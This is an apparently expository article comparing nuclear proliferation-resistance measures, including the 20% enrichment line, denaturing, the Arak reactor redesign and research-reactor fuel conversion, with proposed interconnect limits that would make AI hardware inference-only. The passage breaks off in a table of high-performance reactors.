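# Nuclear Design Limits as Precedents for Inference-Only Computing Hardware

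## What the nuclear limits and the computing limits each try to separate

Nuclear design limits restrict the fuel, layout or size of a civilian nuclear plant so that it remains useful for electricity, research or medicine but is harder to use for weapons. Governments have debated such limits since 1946 and have applied several. Operators of research reactors have swapped bomb-usable fuel for weaker fuel, and engineers have redesigned reactors to produce material poorly suited to weapons. In 2015 Iran agreed with six other governments to limit the number and arrangement of its uranium-enrichment machines. AI policy researchers have since proposed a comparable limit on computing hardware, which would let it run finished AI models for users but not efficiently train new frontier models, the most capable models of their day.

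Both kinds of limit are meant to separate a permitted use of equipment from a feared one. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb, and a data centre that answers customers' questions can also train the next model. If a government bans only the feared use, it has to trust the owner or watch the owner closely, but if it bans the equipment, it gives up the permitted use as well. A design limit is meant to keep the permitted use while making the feared one slow and easy to notice. This can work only if the two uses place physically different demands on the equipment, and if a designer can restrict what differs. For uranium, the difference is in the composition of the material and the work needed to change it, and for AI chips it is in how much data the chips have to exchange.

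### Uranium, plutonium and the 20% line

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, which are isotopes, or atoms of the same element with different masses. Neutrons of any speed can split uranium-235, so it can sustain a chain reaction in an ordinary reactor, while only fast neutrons can split uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with more uranium-235 than natural uranium contains, typically 3% to 5%. Increasing the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment.

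In its safeguards glossary, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, defines low-enriched uranium (LEU) as enriched uranium with less than 20% uranium-235, and highly enriched uranium (HEU) as uranium with 20% or more. Fuel enriched to between 5% and 20% is also called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). The agency classifies HEU as "direct use" material because a state could make a nuclear explosive from it without enriching it further, and LEU as "indirect use" material because it needs more processing first.

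The 20% line between LEU and HEU is a convention on a continuous scale, but it marks a practical difference in how long a state would need to make a weapon. The IAEA estimates the time needed to turn various materials into finished metal parts for a weapon as 7 to 10 days for HEU already in metal form, one to three weeks for HEU in pure chemical compounds, and 3 to 12 months for uranium below 20%. These estimates are conservative because they assume that the state already has every plant it needs and has tested the processes. A limit on enrichment therefore doesn't prevent a state from starting with LEU, but it adds months of work during which inspectors could notice.

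The IAEA also sets a "significant quantity" for each material, the approximate amount at which it can no longer exclude the possibility that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for HEU and 75 kilograms for LEU.

The usual enrichment machine is the gas centrifuge, a cylinder that spins uranium gas at very high speed. The slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre a little richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so operators connect many into a cascade, in which each stage enriches the output of the one before. The same kind of machine can serve a fuel programme or a weapons programme, which is why arms-control agreements address how many centrifuges a state runs and how it connects them. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU),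 which analysts use to estimate a state's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so.

Plutonium, the other main weapons material, is made in reactors. When a uranium-238 nucleus captures a neutron, it becomes plutonium-239 after two radioactive decays, so any reactor with uranium-238 in its fuel makes some plutonium as it runs. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste products, until a reprocessing plant separates it. Its mix of isotopes depends on the reactor and on how long the fuel stays inside, and some mixes suit weapons better than others. The IAEA makes almost no distinction between these mixes. It treats plutonium as direct use material unless 80% or more of it is plutonium-238, and it sets the significant quantity at 8 kilograms. A reactor redesigned to yield a mix poorly suited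 to weapons therefore still produces material that the IAEA has to safeguard as usable in weapons.

The IAEA's *INPRO Collaborative Project*, a 2021 guide to assessing nuclear systems, lists enrichment, reactors and reprocessing as the technologies that can produce direct use material. Design limits can apply to reactors, enrichment plants or fuel. Some research reactors ran on HEU from the start, so their operators held weapons-usable material before the reactors had produced anything, and only a change of fuel could remove it.

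### Inspectors and built-in barriers

Safeguards are the inspections, seals, cameras and accounting the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Their main legal basis is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, which requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks on all their peaceful nuclear material. The state first declares what it holds and where, and plant operators record every transfer. Inspectors then compare these records with their own measurements, take samples, check that seals are intact, review camera footage and confirm that the plant matches the design the state submitted.

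In states with such comprehensive agreements, the IAEA aims to detect any diversion of declared material, any undeclared production at declared sites, and any undeclared material or activity elsewhere in the country. A state could misuse a declared site, for example, by slipping extra uranium into an inspected reactor, irradiating it and removing it to obtain plutonium. The agency tries to make early detection likely enough to deter violations, but it does not promise absolute assurance, and its inspectors cannot physically stop a state that has decided to break the rules.

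Nuclear inspectors concentrate on material because obtaining weapons-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, as Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker finds that the older safeguards, which focused on declared plants, repeatedly missed secret ones, although outsiders discovered the weapons programmes, or the states abandoned them, before any produced a weapon. He knows of no major failure under the stronger safeguards, which date from 1997 and give inspectors wider access. A design limit on a declared plant likewise restrains only that plant, and a state can still try to build another in secret.

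The formal term for building the restraint into the plant itself is proliferation resistance. Most specialists use the definition agreed at an IAEA meeting in October 2002 and published that December in the agency's technical report STR-332. Proliferation resistance is the characteristic of a nuclear energy system that impedes states from diverting nuclear material, producing it without declaring it, or misusing the technology, in order to acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives.

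This wording uses the verb "impede", so resistance is a matter of degree and no plant is completely proof against misuse. It also makes the adversary a state, usually the one that owns the plant. *Proliferation Risk in Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2011), a National Academies workshop summary, includes a reminder that the concept leaves out thieves, terrorists and other non-state actors. A fence and armed guards may keep terrorists away from a reactor, but they do little to stop a government that controls the guards.

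STR-332 also separates intrinsic features, which come from the technical design, from extrinsic measures, which come from the decisions and undertakings of states, such as treaties, export conditions and safeguards. *Designing nuclear energy systems with non-proliferation in mind*, a trade-press article from Innovation News Network, gives examples of intrinsic features, including reactors whose fuel nobody can reach during operation, material in a quantity or form unsuitable for weapons, and buildings with few access points. The categories overlap in practice, since STR-332 counts a design choice that makes inspection easier as an intrinsic feature.

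The IAEA considers both kinds essential and neither sufficient by itself. It also distinguishes resistance from risk. Resistance is how difficult a path to a weapon is, whatever the state intends, while risk also depends on the state's motives and on the consequences. A highly resistant plant run by a government determined to build a weapon may therefore pose more risk than a less resistant one in a country with no interest in weapons.

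### Training, inference and the links between chips

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the model performs well. Inference runs the finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer requests. Both consist largely of huge numbers of multiplications, which companies run on AI chips, specialised processors that do many of them at once. A chip that can run a model can generally also help train one, so a rule that only counted chips would not separate the two uses.

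The largest models do not fit in the memory of a single chip, so operators spread each copy across a pod, a group of AI chips joined by very fast links and large enough to run a model by itself. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) puts the size of such groups at dozens or low hundreds of chips. Chips within a pod constantly exchange intermediate results during both training and inference. A limit on the links inside the pod would therefore impair permitted inference as well as the training it is meant to prevent.

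Training and inference differ in how pods communicate with one another. In conventional large-scale training, developers run many copies of the same model at once and give each copy a different slice of the data. Each copy uses its prediction errors to compute a gradient, a list of the direction and amount of a useful change to each weight. The copies then combine their gradients and all make the same change, so they remain one model. They repeat this cycle with new data every few seconds, for weeks or months. Because the gradient has one entry for each weight, each exchange is roughly as large as the model itself. Without these exchanges, each copy would learn only from its own data and drift away from the others, and the work of many pods would no longer add up to one large training run.

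Serving users requires almost no communication between pods. A request reaches a pod as a short piece of text, and the pod computes an answer and sends it back. The answer doesn't depend on what other pods are doing for other users, so a company can double its capacity by installing a second pod that never communicates with the first. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that training needs many orders of magnitude more traffic between pods than serving does.

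The contrast depends on today's conventional training methods, and researchers are working on others that let copies of a model exchange data far less often. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call such methods the primary threat to the assumption behind a computing limit. The uranium limit is more secure in this respect, because no new algorithm changes how much uranium-235 a fuel rod contains.

### The proposal for inference-only compute

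Inference-only compute is computing hardware limited so that it can serve models but cannot efficiently train frontier models. The most developed version is an interconnect limit, which caps the data that may pass between pods or servers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow connection to everything else, fast enough for the text of requests and answers but too slow for gradients. Kulp and colleagues had proposed the idea earlier that year, and Scher and Thiergart developed it as a way to verify a future agreement in which countries promise not to carry out large training runs. Inspectors would need access to the machines but not to the developer's code. Another approach would build the restriction into the chip, and Scher and Thiergart list inference-only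 chips among the technologies whose development has to start early. As of October 2026, no treaty appears to contain such a limit. In July 2026 Sarbakysh and Moskvin were still testing a prototype on two servers, and they acknowledged that it lacked realism in various ways.

The two papers are not independent, since Scher supervised the later one. They agree that the basic mechanism needs little new technology, and both report serious difficulties. Scher and Thiergart add that most of the verification methods they survey would need years of research before anyone could use them.

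The nuclear vocabulary fits the proposal fairly well. A narrow connection that the manufacturer builds into the hardware would be an intrinsic feature. A cap that the owner sets and an inspector checks would be an extrinsic measure. The prototype is also extrinsic, because the verifier supplies monitoring software and the owner installs it and vouches for the figures. Scher and Thiergart assume the same adversary as STR-332, a well-resourced state that has the hardware and will try to get around the limit, although they expect that many of their methods would also help a government regulate companies at home.

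The use that a limit is meant to prevent is harder to define for computing than for uranium. A capped pod can still train small models on its own, so the limit separates large training runs from everything else. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that a training run's size is only sometimes a proxy for how dangerous the resulting model is. They also say that agreements may one day have to cover inference itself, or the further training that developers give a model after the first large run. An interconnect limit designed to leave inference alone would not address harm from running a model. How far the comparison with nuclear technology holds is also disputed.

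## Reactors and fuels designed to yield poor weapons material, 1946 to Arak

### The hope of "denatured" material

The idea that a technical change could make nuclear material safe to leave in national hands dates from the first year after the atomic bombings. In early 1946 a US State Department committee under Dean Acheson, with a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, drew up a plan for international control of atomic energy. The department published it on 28 March, and it became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946).

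The consultants did not believe that inspectors could police dangerous plants in national hands, so they proposed that an international agency run every dangerous activity and leave the rest to nations and companies. They called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve one of three problems: obtaining the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality and quantity, or turning these into a weapon. They also counted plants that could help only after "subtle alterations." A safe activity physically could not contribute to a weapon, whatever the operator wanted, and needed little supervision. The consultants wanted the safe category to be large because they thought a complete international monopoly would be hard to live under.

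Denaturing uranium-235 or plutonium means mixing in another isotope of the same element, which spoils the material for explosives but leaves it usable as fuel. Isotopes of one element behave alike chemically, so ordinary chemical processing cannot separate them, and a state would need an isotope separation plant to do so. Uranium-235 denatured with enough uranium-238 is now called low-enriched uranium.

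The consultants argued that nations could own even large power reactors if these ran on denatured fuel and their design, construction and operation were supervised. To misuse such a reactor, the owner would have to shut it down, remove the radioactive waste and the denaturant from the fuel, and build weapons plants. They estimated that the owner might need two or three years before it could make a small number of weapons.

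They acknowledged the limits of this scheme. The fuel for safe reactors had to come from dangerous ones, so about half of all atomic power would remain with the international agency. New techniques might also make denatured material usable in a bomb. They warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed". The same is true of a computing limit when training methods change.

Public discussion concentrated on denaturing, which Time magazine called the "heart & soul" of the report. Twelve senior figures from the Manhattan Project, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had sat on Lilienthal's board, responded in a State Department release of 9 April 1946. They wrote that control "based solely on denaturing" could not provide adequate safety, and that the report had never claimed it could.

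The scientists estimated that a state would probably need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but only some months if it already had the plants. They thought it unwise to count on denaturing for even a one-year delay unless outsiders could be reasonably sure that no such plants existed. In some cases, denaturing would make a weapon much less effective without preventing it. They still expected denaturing to help as part of a wider system of control.

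This largely explains why the hope weakened. The delay depends on both the fuel and what else the state has built, perhaps in secret, and only inspectors or intelligence services can find that out. The wider system also never came into being. The United States and the Soviet Union put rival proposals to the United Nations, and the talks reached an impasse, according to a study for the U.S. Congress.

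Denaturing survived for uranium as low-enriched fuel and the 20% line, but it shifted part of the problem to plutonium, because a running reactor turns some of the uranium-238 into it. Whether denaturing could work for plutonium depended on how much a poor mix of isotopes hinders a bomb-maker, a question the scientists of 1946 could not discuss in public. The answer affected the whole civilian industry, because power reactors produce such a mix in ordinary operation, without an added denaturant.

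### Reactor-grade plutonium and the fuel-cycle evaluation

By the 1970s several countries planned to reprocess their spent fuel and reuse the plutonium in power reactors. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. On 28 October 1976 President Gerald Ford said that the United States would no longer regard reprocessing as necessary and inevitable, and that reprocessing should go ahead only if there was sound reason to think the world could overcome the proliferation risks.

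Jimmy Carter went further on 7 April 1977, indefinitely deferring commercial reprocessing and plutonium recycling in the United States. He also called for an international study of fuel cycles that would give countries less access to weapons-usable material. Both presidents wanted to leave plutonium in the spent fuel rather than separate it and rely on its poor isotopic mix to keep it out of weapons.

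The study that Carter wanted became the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which ran from October 1977 to February 1980. Experts from several dozen countries worked in eight groups on subjects from uranium supply to reprocessing and research reactors. They concluded that technical measures could greatly reduce the risk of theft but could do only a limited amount to stop a government from acquiring weapons. They also declined to rank fuel cycles by danger, because they thought no single judgement would hold for every country and for the future. They looked to safeguards and international institutions for most of the protection.

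This result disappointed anyone who had hoped for a fuel cycle that was safe by design. Technical measures could still help, though, and the participants supported lowering the enrichment of research reactor fuel, which would remove weapons-usable fuel from those reactors altogether.

In 1977 the US government disclosed that it had successfully tested a nuclear device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. Critics have questioned how much the test proves. In 1962 "reactor-grade" covered all plutonium below weapons grade, and the government has not published the exact mix of isotopes, so the material may have been better for weapons than the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel from a power reactor.

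The official case does not depend on that one test. In a 1997 assessment of options for surplus plutonium, the US Department of Energy concluded that both unsophisticated proliferators and advanced nuclear-weapon states could use reactor-grade plutonium in weapons, though it accepted that a poorer isotopic mix creates difficulties. Most participants in the debate agree that a weapons programme would prefer weapons-grade material, but they disagree about whether the difference is large enough to justify lighter controls on reactor-grade material. The IAEA applies the same significant quantity to both grades, which in effect rejects lighter controls.

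### How the Generation IV method rates a design

The Generation IV International Forum, a group of governments that cooperate on advanced reactors, has an evaluation method that reflects this distinction between preference and usability. The method's sixth revision appeared in 2011. Analysts first define the threat, including the state's aims, abilities and strategy. The state might secretly divert declared material, misuse a declared plant, break out openly or copy the technology at a hidden site.

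The analysts then identify the material or equipment that the state would want and set out each pathway from there to a weapon. They rate each pathway on six measures:

- technical difficulty for the state
- cost to the state
- time needed
- type of fissile material obtained
- probability that inspectors detect the attempt
- how efficiently inspectors can use their resources to detect it

Analysts rank material types by how strongly a weapons-maker would prefer them. Plutonium from long-irradiated fuel is less desirable than weapons-grade plutonium, so it rates better, but it does not count as harmless. The method gives no overall score, so a high rating on one pathway cannot hide a low rating on another. A designer can compare two versions of a plant and see which pathways a change obstructs and which it leaves open. Four of the measures concern the obstacles the state faces and the material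 it obtains, while the two on detection also depend on inspectors having access.

### The redesign of the Arak reactor

Governments negotiated a change of this kind for a heavy-water research reactor near Arak, Iran. Iran began building it in October 2004, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, which allows a reactor to run on natural, unenriched uranium. Iran originally planned a reactor with a thermal power of 40 megawatts and a core of about 150 fuel assemblies, which it called the IR-40.

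This design was well suited to making plutonium. In natural-uranium fuel, uranium-238 absorbs nearly all the neutrons that the chain reaction can spare, and each absorption leads to plutonium. This leaves few neutrons for experiments or medical isotopes, so designers compensate with higher power and a larger core, which produce even more plutonium. The Arms Control Association's *A Win-Win Solution for Iran's Arak Reactor* describes a case in which the fuel stays in the core for about three and a half years. The cooling pool would hold 27 kilograms of plutonium after the third refuelling, and the core might hold another 20.

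Most of that plutonium would not have been weapons grade, but the isotopic mix depends on how long the fuel stays in the reactor, which the operator decides.

Enriched fuel reduces plutonium production because a smaller core with less uranium-238 can produce the neutrons that researchers need. Olli Heinonen, formerly the IAEA's head of safeguards, had proposed the change by 2011 as a way to bring Iran back to negotiations. Kemp (2015), a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later studied it in support of the talks. He found that low-enriched fuel would slow plutonium production even in an unaltered core. Both of his methods kept the reactor's power and safety characteristics, and Iran could have adopted either at any point in the reactor's life. If Iran changed only the fuel, it could presumably reverse the change by loading the old fuel again.

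The 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, went further and required a new core. Under *Annex I*, the deal's list of nuclear measures, Iran agreed to rebuild the reactor so as to minimise plutonium production and "not to produce weapon-grade plutonium in normal operation". The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, has published the annex. The table compares the two designs. The plutonium output for the original design is the figure Iranian officials gave during the talks, according to Rappler.

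| | Original design | 2015 redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal power | 40 MW | no more than 20 MW |
| Fuel | natural uranium | up to 3.67% uranium-235 |
| Fuel assemblies | about 150 | about 78 |
| Plutonium output | about 8 kg a year | about 1.1 kg per cycle of some 250 days |
| Share of plutonium-239 | depends on how long the fuel stays in | about 78% at the end of a planned cycle |

The annex gives about 850 grams of plutonium-239 at 78% purity, which works out to about 1.1 kilograms of plutonium in total. The original reactor would have made roughly one significant quantity a year. The redesigned one would have needed more than seven cycles, or at least five years of uninterrupted operation, to make that much.

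The mix, at 78% plutonium-239, is also well below the 93% or so that is usual for weapons-grade material. The 78% figure applies to a complete cycle. The qualifier "in normal operation" is there because an operator who departed from the plan might obtain a different mix, so the design needed inspectors to confirm how Iran ran the reactor.

The redesign preserved the reactor's civilian purpose. The annex provides for irradiation channels, beams for experiments and a central test position with a strong neutron flux, at half the original power. The redesign would have made the reactor better suited to its declared purpose while reducing its usefulness for producing weapons material, which other governments feared Iran would do. This made the change easier to negotiate.

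### The measures around the new design

Iran promised not to finish the reactor to its original design. It agreed to remove the existing calandria, the vessel that holds the fuel channels and the heavy water, and fill its openings with concrete. The vessel would stay in Iran, where the IAEA could check that it was permanently unusable. Iran also agreed to stop making natural-uranium fuel for the old design and to store the existing stock under continuous IAEA monitoring until the new reactor was running. It would then convert that fuel to another chemical form or exchange it for natural uranium.

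Iran would own the reactor and manage the project, while a working group of the foreign governments helped with design, equipment and construction. Iran had to submit the final design to the Joint Commission, the parties' oversight body for the deal. The commission aimed to approve the design within three months, and Iran could invoke the dispute procedure if approval took longer. The IAEA would monitor construction and report to the working group, which would confirm that construction followed the approved design.

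The Joint Commission also had to approve the fuel design. An international partnership would make the first load of fuel outside Iran and then help Iran produce later loads. This gave the foreign partners knowledge of the reactor and some control over when it could start.

Because the reactor would still make plutonium, Iran agreed to send all its spent fuel abroad for the reactor's lifetime, normally within a year of unloading it or once it was safe to move. NTI's *Arak Nuclear Complex* names Russia as the likely destination. Iran also promised not to reprocess spent fuel for 15 years, including in the months between unloading and shipment, and said it did not intend to do so afterwards.

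### What became of the site

Iran disabled the old core with concrete in January 2016, according to Iran International's *Iran Prepares To Revive Arak Nuclear Reactor, With Chinese Help Or Alone*. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Britain took its place in the working group. Shafaq News (2026), an Iraqi outlet, reports that the group failed to meet its obligations and that Iran continued by itself. This is one outlet's account, but Iran International had already reported that the rebuilding had slowed. In March 2021 an Iranian official said that Iran would test the reactor without nuclear fuel and bring it into full operation later that year.

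In its May 2025 quarterly report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the IAEA recorded that Iran had moved the Arak reactor's expected commissioning from 2023 to 2025, with operation to follow in 2026. Inspectors who visited on 14 May 2025 found only minor civil construction under way.

Fuel production was further along. Iran had made 129 kilograms of uranium into pellets for the reactor, roughly two-fifths of a full load if the core kept the size in the 2015 concept. Iran was making this fuel itself, although the annex had called for a first load from abroad. The IAEA gives the enrichment only as "up to 5%", so its figures do not show whether Iran kept to the agreed ceiling of 3.67%.

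Israel bombed the unfinished reactor in June 2025. The IAEA confirmed the strike, and Iran had planned to start the reactor in 2026 (Cyprus Mail, *Israeli strikes hit Iranian reactor being built, nearby plant, IAEA says*, 2025). According to Dawn, the Israeli military said it had targeted the structure of the reactor's core seal, which it called a key component in plutonium production. The reactor contained no nuclear material, so the strike posed no radiation danger.

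In August 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom used a mechanism in the 2015 deal to restore earlier UN Security Council resolutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. Those resolutions require Iran to suspend all heavy-water projects, including construction of this reactor, which the same three governments had promised in 2015 to help build.

A further Israeli attack on 27 March 2026 severely damaged the neighbouring heavy water plant. Some press reports applied the IAEA's phrase "no longer operational" to the reactor, which had never operated. Kurdistan24's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Says Iranian Heavy Water Plant Damaged After Israeli Strike* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Iran never completed the reactor or converted it as the deal required. The IAEA's findings support the claim that the reactor was never completed, but they show that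 its conversion was still in progress in May 2025, when Iran was preparing low-enriched fuel for it.

The IAEA reported in June 2026 that it had not had access to the reactor since that May 2025 visit (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). By 13 November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the nuclear facilities bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Outsiders therefore know the reactor's condition mainly from satellite images.

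### Barriers in the design and barriers outside it

The new design for Arak had lower power, a smaller core and low-enriched fuel, which together would have reduced the plutonium output and made its isotopic mix worse for weapons. These three barriers were never tested in operation because Iran never finished the reactor. The concrete in the old vessel was also a physical barrier, but it only prevented Iran from reusing that vessel. Iran could still try to build another, and the IAEA would have to detect that.

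The remaining barriers depended on people outside the plant. Foreign partners had to supply the first fuel, a foreign government had to accept the spent fuel, the Joint Commission had to approve the design, and inspectors had to watch construction, operation and the stock of old fuel. Several of these arrangements lapsed before the attacks of June 2025. Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal altogether in February 2021, and the IAEA could then no longer check how Iran was using certain shielded cells, which are rooms for handling radioactive material. Inspectors could still visit the reactor under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement until the attacks.

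Iran's power reactor at Bushehr shows how far negotiators were willing to rely on suppliers. *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a guide from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that the reactor produces large amounts of plutonium. The deal's annex does not change the reactor's design, but it records Iran's intention to ship the spent fuel abroad.

The Arak redesign would have produced plutonium with a poor isotopic mix, the feature closest to the denaturing of 1946. This was probably the weakest part of the redesign, because IAEA rules would have treated the plutonium just as strictly. Reducing the quantity of plutonium mattered more, because it lengthened the time needed to accumulate 8 kilograms from about one year to at least five. Inspectors and foreign governments could have used those years to respond, provided that they still had access and the spent fuel had not already left the country.

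## Converting research reactors to low-enriched fuel

Research reactors produce neutrons, rather than electricity, for studying materials, making medical isotopes, and treating silicon for the electronics industry. The reactors are small, and many are at universities, which guard them far more lightly than states guard weapons plants. For decades, many research reactors ran on HEU. Conversion replaces the HEU with LEU, so the reactor keeps working and the dangerous material leaves the site.

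### From exports of HEU to the conversion programme

The United States began exporting research reactors in the 1950s under Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, and the Soviet Union supplied reactors to its allies. The early American exports used uranium enriched to no more than 20%. Both suppliers later moved to highly enriched uranium (HEU), which produces more neutrons from a small core and lasts longer between refuellings. According to World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026), most research reactors built until the late 1970s used HEU, some of it enriched to as much as 93%.

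In 1978, a year after Carter deferred commercial reprocessing, the US Department of Energy started the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors programme. Its engineers developed low-enriched fuels and helped operators in the US and abroad adopt them. The Soviet Union began a similar effort around the same time, lowering the enrichment of the fuel it exported from 80% to 36%, which was still highly enriched. The work stalled around the end of the Soviet period, and American and Russian laboratories resumed it together in the 1990s. Russia eventually converted all the research reactors it had installed outside the former Soviet Union, according to Physics Today's *Reactor conversions need time, not more money* (2016), but its government did not make converting its domestic reactors a priority.

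The first American demonstration of conversion took place in 1981 at the University of Michigan's Ford Nuclear Reactor, where operators replaced the fuel a few assemblies at a time over three years. The spent highly enriched fuel stayed on campus until October 1987. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016), the main independent review of the programme, concluded that the threat from this fuel had remained largely unchanged for almost six years after the official conversion.

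No treaty obliges a country to use LEU in a new research reactor, but doing so became the norm. Suppliers grew reluctant to sell HEU, and engineers could design a new core around LEU from the beginning, which is much easier than fitting it into a core designed for HEU. Germany's FRM II, a research reactor at Garching near Munich that started in 2004, is the best-known exception in the West.

### Why weaker fuel has to be denser

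Uranium-235 supplies nearly all the fission in these reactors, so a converted core needs at least as much of it as before. At 93% enrichment, about 1.08 kilograms of uranium contains one kilogram of uranium-235 (1 ÷ 0.93). At 19.75%, the usual enrichment of research reactor fuel because it is just under the 20% limit, it takes about 5.06 kilograms (1 ÷ 0.1975). The reactor therefore needs about 4.7 times as much uranium.

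The extra material is almost all uranium-238, which rises from 0.08 kilograms to about 4.06. Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, so a converted core usually needs somewhat more uranium-235 than this calculation gives, and it delivers fewer neutrons to experiments.

An operator could make room for the additional uranium by enlarging the core, but this would spread the neutrons over a greater volume and require rebuilding structures that were not designed to be changed. The alternative is to keep the fuel plates the same size and pack 4.7 times as much uranium into each cubic centimetre. The mass of uranium per cubic centimetre, called the uranium density, largely determines which reactors can convert.

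### Aluminide, silicide and uranium–molybdenum

Most research reactor fuel consists of thin plates. The usual kind, dispersion fuel, has particles of a uranium compound in aluminium powder between two sheets of aluminium. The uranium density depends on how much uranium the compound contains and how many particles a manufacturer can press into the plate. The table gives approximate maximum densities for the main types. The third column shows each density divided by 4.7, which gives the highest density of 93%-enriched fuel that an LEU version could replace in the same volume.

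| Fuel type | Uranium density (g per cm³) | Densest 93% fuel it can replace (g per cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium aluminide, dispersed | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Uranium oxide, dispersed | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Uranium silicide, dispersed | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Uranium–molybdenum, dispersed | 8 | 1.7 |
| Uranium–molybdenum, solid metal | 15.5 | 3.3 |

Aluminide was already the common HEU fuel, and denser versions of it allowed some less demanding reactors to convert. Silicide made conversion practical for many more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, approved it in 1988. TRIGA reactors, a popular American design for training and research, switched to an LEU fuel of uranium and zirconium hydride.

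Silicide fuel could not meet the needs of the most powerful research reactors. In the early 2000s engineers expected dispersed uranium–molybdenum fuel to do so. At the end of 2004 some test plates swelled excessively and burst during irradiation in American and European reactors, according to FRM II's *Facts on research and implication of the conversion*, the operator's public account. The uranium–molybdenum particles had reacted with the aluminium around them. Developers improved the material, but it proved inadequate again in tests around 2013.

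American and German engineers then concentrated on the solid version, called monolithic fuel, which is a foil of uranium with 10% molybdenum. It has little contact with aluminium and the highest density anyone expects to achieve. It also needs a different manufacturing process, which caused much of the later delay. The National Academies committee found that the American programme had settled on the fuel without seriously considering how to manufacture it, recycle the scrap or dispose of it after use, and that fuel manufacturers had not been involved enough in its development. Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas at Austin, a long-standing advocate of conversion, told Physics Today that the Department of Energy had spent many years on fuels that nobody could fabricate.

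How much performance a reactor loses depends on whether a dense enough low-enriched fuel exists. If one does, the loss can be small. FRM II's operator puts it at no more than 10% of the neutron flux (the number of neutrons passing through a given area each second), averaged over all the reactor's scientific instruments. Otherwise, the owner has to accept a weaker reactor, rebuild it, or wait for a suitable fuel. Most owners of the highest-performance reactors have chosen to wait.

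### What the programme has achieved

In December 2025 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that now runs the programme, announced the 111th conversion or confirmed shutdown since 1978 (NNSA, *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan*, 2025). Kyoto University had converted two cores of its critical assembly, a very low-power reactor for experiments with different fuel arrangements, to a uranium–molybdenum fuel developed for it.

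An earlier total of 109, in NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors*, consisted of 104 reactors and five facilities that make medical isotopes. The Kyoto assembly accounts for two of the 111, because NNSA (2024) had counted its third core as number 110 a year earlier.

The figure also combines conversions with shutdowns. By spring 2016 NNSA had converted 68 reactors and one isotope facility, and had confirmed that another 26 reactors had closed. NNSA's 2025 announcement gives no such breakdown. The balance had already moved towards closures:

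| Period | Conversions | Confirmed shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2008 | 18 | 6 |
| 2009–2014 | 9 | 17 |

Seven of the 17 later shutdowns were in Russia. The National Academies committee found that very few closures resulted from efforts to reduce the use of HEU. Owners closed reactors because computer simulations had made them obsolete, because they had no remaining mission, or to save money. A closure still helps if the HEU leaves the site, but it is weak evidence that owners will accept a design limit.

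A reactor also counts as converted once operators insert one LEU assembly, even if HEU remains elsewhere in the core. The committee recommended that the programme report separately on conversions in progress, completed conversions, shutdowns and the amount of HEU still on site. It added that a few reactors consume most of the HEU used each year, so a count of converted reactors overstates how much HEU use has fallen.

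The programme's target completion date slipped by 17 years between 2009 and 2015. In 2009 the programme planned to qualify monolithic fuel, which means proving to regulators that it performs safely, by 2011 and to convert the remaining 125 reactors by 2018. By 2015 it planned to qualify the fuel by 2022 and to convert or close the last 112 reactors by 2035. Part of the delay came from a longer list of reactors, which grew from 129 to 200 between 2009 and 2014 as the programme took in defence-related reactors. The rest came from failed irradiation tests and manufacturing problems.

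In 2016 NNSA hoped to deal with another 61 facilities by 2035, but the total rose by only 16 in almost ten years, so even that date looks doubtful. The National Academies committee counted 74 civilian research reactors that still used HEU, held it or planned to use it, with more than 40% of them in Russia. Cooperation between the United States and Russia had already broken down, and plans to convert four more Russian reactors were on hold. Work continues elsewhere, and in January 2026 Kazakh and American specialists met to plan LEU fuel production for Kazakhstan's IGR reactor, according to the National Nuclear Center of Kazakhstan's *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program* (2026).

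### The high-performance reactors

The operator of FRM II lists eight high-performance reactors outside Russia that are still licensed to run on highly enriched uranium. All eight use uranium enriched to 93%, and the operator says that nobody has yet converted a reactor of this class.

| Reactor | Country | First ran | Thermal power | Present fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRM II | Germany | 2004 | 20 MW | silicide |
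| High Flux Reactor (RHF) | France | 1971 | 58.3 MW | aluminide |
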